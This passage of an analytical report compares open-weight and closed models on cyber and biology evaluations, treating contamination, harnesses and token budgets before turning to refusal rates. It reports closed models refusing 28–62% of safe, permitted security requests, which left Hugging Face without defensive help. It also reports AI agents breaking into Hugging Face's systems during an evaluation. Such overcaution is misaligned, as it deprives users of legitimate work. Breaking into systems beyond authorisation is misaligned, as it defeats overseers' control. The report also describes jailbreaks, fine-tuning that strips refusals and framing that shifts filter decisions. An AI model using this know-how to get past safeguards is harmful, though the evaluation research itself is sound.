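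The training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 also raised the model's Intelligence Index score by seven points, so some of the cyber improvement may come from better general skills.

Two earlier Z.ai models show a similar pattern. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, and GLM-5.1, which has the same base model, scored 68.7%, as noze reports from the public leaderboard. Z.ai submitted both results and used the same harness. On Epoch AI's general index, GLM-5.1's central score was only about three points higher than GLM-5's, well within the margin of error. Later training can apparently change a model's cyber ability much more than its general score.

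### Contamination and private tests

Contamination, which means training on benchmark questions or close imitations of them, can make any model look better than it is. If open-weight developers do this more than closed developers, the gap on general benchmarks will look too small.

One way to look for this effect is to compare public and private tests of the same broad skill. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about four points on the public SWE-bench Verified, but by 18 on the private PortBench. This fits Epoch AI's warning that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

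Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees the same problem in Kimi K3. He suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to standard benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere, and he thinks open-weight models sometimes lack large closed models' ability to generalise. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, and he presents this as an impression rather than a test result.

The lower scores on private tests were measured, but explanations for them are still conjecture. PortBench also requires longer work than fixing a single fault. To tell contamination from a lack of skill, an evaluator would need new questions that closely match the old ones in type and difficulty.

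Contamination doesn't seem to explain GLM-5.2's cyber results. CAISI used public cyber benchmarks and AISI used its own suite, but both found the model comparable to Opus 4.6. Unless the two sets of tasks overlap, memorised answers to public exercises would not have helped on AISI's tests. Closed models may also benefit from having seen old questions, which is one possible reason GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the rebuilt ExploitBench.

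### Token limits

A token limit can stop a model before it finishes a task. Tighter limits lower scores for both open-weight and closed models, but how much each model's score drops depends on how well it would have used the extra tokens.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* shows how much the token limit can change a cyber result. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model, initially completed half of the tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit, because only failed tasks were rerun. If closed models make better use of long runs than open-weight models do, a low limit would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

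Token limits are unlikely to explain AISI's estimate for short tasks, because each open-weight model still matched the same closed model with a much larger token budget. That check doesn't cover long simulated attacks, where a model may need many more tokens to recover from mistakes.

CAISI's budget for CTF-Archive and PortBench was smaller, at one million weighted tokens. Tokens the model writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens it processes, including rereads, count at 2%. A model that reasons at length uses up this budget faster than a concise one. CAISI reports results at only one budget, so it is unclear whether a larger budget would help V4 Pro or GPT-5.5 more.

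### Harnesses

A poor harness can make an open-weight model look weaker in cyber without affecting its score on multiple-choice science questions, which it can answer without tools. This would widen the apparent difference between domains.

In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo tested this by running several models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and then in a different harness. Open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. Iozzo also found that post-training mattered more than architecture.

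This study is useful because it both changes the harness and compares models. But it covers only bug finding, the first part of an attack, so it doesn't show that a better harness would let GLM-5.1 match Mythos Preview at building exploits.

A post published by APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a system for finding vulnerabilities that reproduced discoveries credited to the most advanced closed models. The system also found previously unknown flaws with both Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1. The author concludes that much of the ability lies in the harness around the model. These successes show what is possible, but they don't measure how often each model would succeed or how many false alarms it would raise.

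*We have Mythos at Home* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, gives an idea of how large the harness's effect might be. It tested whether models could find flaws that let users reach other people's data by changing an identifier, and scored them using F1, which falls when a model misses flaws or reports ones that don't exist. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with only a prompt and Claude Code scored 32%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. The system's lead over GLM-5.2 was two to three times GLM-5.2's lead over Claude Code. Semgrep has an interest in showing that its system adds value, and the system may also use a different model, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

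The amount of help a task gives the model can matter as much. CyberGym has several levels that give a model more or less information about the flaw, and noze reports that one model's score varied fivefold between the levels with the least and the most information. Two evaluators using different levels could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model's cyber ability.

CAISI reduced these problems by using the same basic harness for every model, but the results could still understate V4 Pro's capabilities if that harness suits GPT-5.5 better.

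### Compressed weights, prompts and elicitation

Running a large model is expensive, so companies often compress its weights. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its own customers. CAISI used the closed models through their usual commercial services, so its choice of compression could have lowered only the open-weight scores. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test, so any loss there was probably small. It reports no such check for cyber, where small errors could accumulate over hundreds of actions.

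CAISI's prompt for mathematics had the opposite effect. It used Z.ai's instructions for the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its level of confidence. Without this prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. That is a large change when scores are close to 100%. For example, a fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 3.6, equivalent to more than 200 points on CAISI's ability scale.

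If the prompt helped only GLM-5.2, it raised the model's general results but not its cyber results. CAISI still found that the model lagged further behind in general capabilities than in cyber. Without the prompt, that difference would then have been larger, and so would the disagreement with Epoch AI.

AISI's cyber tests probably err in the other direction and underestimate the open-weight models, because AISI made no special effort to optimise them. AISI judged the underestimate to be slight, but did not run a second test with more elicitation to check. It may be right about the effect of better prompts and settings, but the underestimate would be larger for an attacker who could repeat the kind of training that produced GLM-5.3.

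## How does the gap change once refusals are counted?

CAISI switched off closed models' system-level safeguards when it measured their cyber ability, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. With those safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers, many closed models refuse a large share of cyber work, while open-weight models refuse very little. The gap for the public is therefore often smaller than the gap in capability scores, and on risky cyber requests open-weight models can do more than closed ones.

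### Latent and available capability

Latent capability is what a model can do when no safeguard gets in the way. Available capability is the part of it that a particular user can actually get. If a refused request gives the user nothing, and the model is no more likely to refuse hard requests than easy ones, then

available score = latent score × share of requests answered

On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with system-level safeguards off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The table applies the formula to hypothetical refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and assumes that GLM-5.2 refuses nothing.

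| Share of requests GPT-5.5 answers | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.7% | 21.4% | GPT-5.5 by 19 points |
| 75% | 30.5% | 21.4% | GPT-5.5 by 9 points |
| 53% | about 21% | 21.4% | None |
| 25% | 10.2% | 21.4% | GLM-5.2 by 11 points |

A much lower refusal rate is enough to close a smaller latent gap. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, which was enough to bring it down to Kimi K3's level if refusals count as failures.

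Users who meet a refusal can try another model, so open-weight models should be compared with the best closed model that will answer. On the ABC-Bench biology task of disguising a DNA sequence from suppliers' checks, the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nothing and scored 78%, while the open-weight Kimi K2.5 averaged 44% on the attempts it didn't refuse. GPT-5.4, also closed, refused the task, so comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.4 alone would suggest that the open-weight model offered more help.

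Refusals can limit open-weight models too, but only for people who use them as released. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that further training can remove almost all of a model's refusals. For anyone able to do that, the model's available capability equals its latent capability. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

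### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested refusals separately. It used the public versions of GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus models, with their filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding a filter, as someone who had downloaded the weights might.

In one test, CAISI gave models 30 cyber requests on subjects such as developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both with and without a jailbreak. For each model, CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

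GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it never refused. These tasks ask for a working exploit without an openly malicious scenario. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work.

Other open-weight models gave similar results. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. Safeguards hardly affected AISI's own tests of open-weight models either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a short task, usually one that required working out what a program does without its source code, but AISI could still measure the model's ability.

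In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered a smaller share than the other Chinese models in the comparison. The difference from the American models remained when CAISI used public jailbreaks.

This biology test measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct. CAISI judged detail by the percentage of relevant keywords in each response, so a wrong answer can still count as detailed. GLM-5.2's good scores on laboratory questions suggest that many of its answers would be useful, but this test used different questions. A novice who follows a detailed but mistaken protocol could be worse off than one who got a refusal. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer, but only indirect evidence that it gives more effective help.

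### SaferAI's tests

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind Opus 4.7 in capability, but a user would get more help from GLM-5.2 on these cyber tasks because of Opus 4.7's refusals. The refusals also make the capability comparison less reliable. They left the benchmark unfinished, so Opus 4.7 has no full score on it, and SaferAI's estimate of the cyber lag presumably relies on partial results or other tests.

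GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks but most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, probably because the two organisations asked for different things. CAISI's requests stated a harmful purpose, whereas SaferAI set technical tasks closer to those in ExploitBench, where CAISI also saw no refusals. GLM-5.2's refusals apparently depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work involved.

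GLM-5.2 will therefore look well protected on a test of only openly malicious requests and unprotected on a test of technical tasks. Both results are accurate, but the technical tasks are a better guide to available capability because they involve the same kind of work as the capability benchmarks.

### CyberDualEval

Neither of those evaluations measured refusals and success on the same large set of requests. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, did so for seven closed and three open-weight models. They took 430 software vulnerabilities, mostly real ones that were already public, and made three separate requests about each:

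- Analysis: find a flaw in the code and explain it.
- Demonstration: show that a described flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
- Exploit: use the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as running code remotely.

Demonstrations range from harmless to nearly finished attacks, so three security experts rated how much work a successful one would leave for an attacker, using a four-level scale. Saebo and colleagues classed all the analysis requests and the demonstrations in the two lower levels as safe (587 requests), and the other 703 requests as risky.

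They also tested whether the scale measured real danger by giving two open-weight models a working demonstration and asking for an exploit. With demonstrations from the top level of the scale, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. But a fair number of the individual labels are debatable, because pairs of experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82% of the time.

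For 401 of the 1,290 requests, the researchers could check automatically whether the model had succeeded. The last column below gives the success rate on the 162 of those requests that were risky, counting refusals as failures.

| Models | Safe demonstrations refused | Risky demonstrations refused | Risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
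| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek refused five and MiMo refused ten. The gap reverses when measured by the share of risky requests completed. Even the weakest of these three open-weight models completed 18 percentage points more of them than GPT-5.6 Terra, the best closed model.

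The reversal applies to the closed models tested, all of which came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model from Google or another company might refuse less, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in biology. Saebo and colleagues also ran each request only once and used separate harnesses for the Claude, GPT and open-weight models. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a difference as large as zero versus about 60%.

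The choice of tasks is a greater limitation, because nearly a third come from a public database of exploits, where an attacker could find working code without any model. A high completion rate is therefore less worrying here than it would be for unknown vulnerabilities, on which the strongest closed models have a larger advantage before refusals are counted.

### Refusals of safe requests

The five strictest closed models also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, at the lower end of that range, refused every demonstration request but only five of the 430 analysis requests, so it was still useful for finding and understanding flaws.

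Claude Opus 5.5 was at the upper end and also refused about half of the analysis requests. It succeeded on 78% of the safe requests that it helped with and the researchers could check, compared with 62–68% of all the safe requests the open-weight models received. This suggests that Opus 5.5 has greater underlying ability, but the comparison isn't exact because its successes were all on analysis, while the open-weight models also attempted demonstrations.

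Opus 5.5's high success rate partly made up for its refusals. If only the least dangerous level of demonstration counts as safe, the model completed 66.2% of the safe requests that the researchers could check, slightly more than DeepSeek's 63.1%.

That result probably makes Opus 5.5 look more helpful than it was across the whole benchmark. Since it refused every demonstration, a score of 66.2% means it completed about 147 of the 190 analysis requests in the checked subset. It therefore refused at most 43 of those, but at least 166 of the 240 analysis requests outside the subset. The checked requests named the files to search and asked for an answer in a fixed format, which may have made them less likely to trigger the safeguards.

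In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Leading closed models refused to help with critical parts of Hugging Face's defence, Saebo and colleagues write. The company switched to GLM-5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported. Although GLM-5.2 was weaker than the closed models, it was more useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse the work.

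### Where the refusals come from

In CyberDualEval, the companies' safeguards around the closed models caused 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals, either by filtering content or by automatically switching to another model. The models themselves declined only 28 times. This is why capability tests with those safeguards switched off can give such different results from ordinary use. The models might have declined some of the other 5,586 requests too, because a filter often stopped the work before the model had a chance to refuse.

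When a request triggers Opus 5.5's cyber filter, Anthropic's service can pass it to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues counted this as a refusal and stopped the test. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were of this kind. A customer might still have got some help from Opus 5, so a score of zero for Opus 5.5 may understate how much Anthropic's service can help.

Available capability can fall from one model to the next even while latent capability rises. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41% of the risky requests, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, completed none. Anthropic's models went from 22% with Opus 4.8 to zero with Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Terra also refused much earlier, after an average of about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 367,000 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

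In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused after it had already left a working demonstration or exploit in its workspace. Counting those cases simply as refusals would understate the help a user received.

### Vetted users

Some people can use closed models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme.

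For these users, the gap is closer to the one the institutes measured. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so a defender who can use it freely has a large advantage over an attacker who has only GLM-5.2. A defender without that access may be limited to a closed model that refuses the work or an open-weight model the attacker can also download.

### When closed models' safeguards fail

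Someone with a working jailbreak can get more of a closed model's capability than an ordinary customer can, so a high refusal rate in a benchmark doesn't mean that capability is out of reach. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and other attacks might work against Claude.

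CyberDualEval provides some independent evidence on both models. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in that study, so for most technical requests there may be no safeguard to defeat. Similarly, in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 mainly refused requests with an openly malicious purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 completed some risky requests without any special effort to get past its safeguards, and Opus 5.5 completed none.

Safeguards can also respond inconsistently to ordinary information about the user. On a sample of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added short, realistic descriptions of who was asking and why. GPT-5.6 Terra then refused between 20.8% and 50.6% of risky requests, depending on the description, down from 54.5% without one. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered only 37.0% to 50.7% of safe ones, down from 53.4%.

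The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness like this for all its customers at once, or tighten a filter that lets too much through. The gap the public experiences can therefore change within days, even if no one releases a new model.
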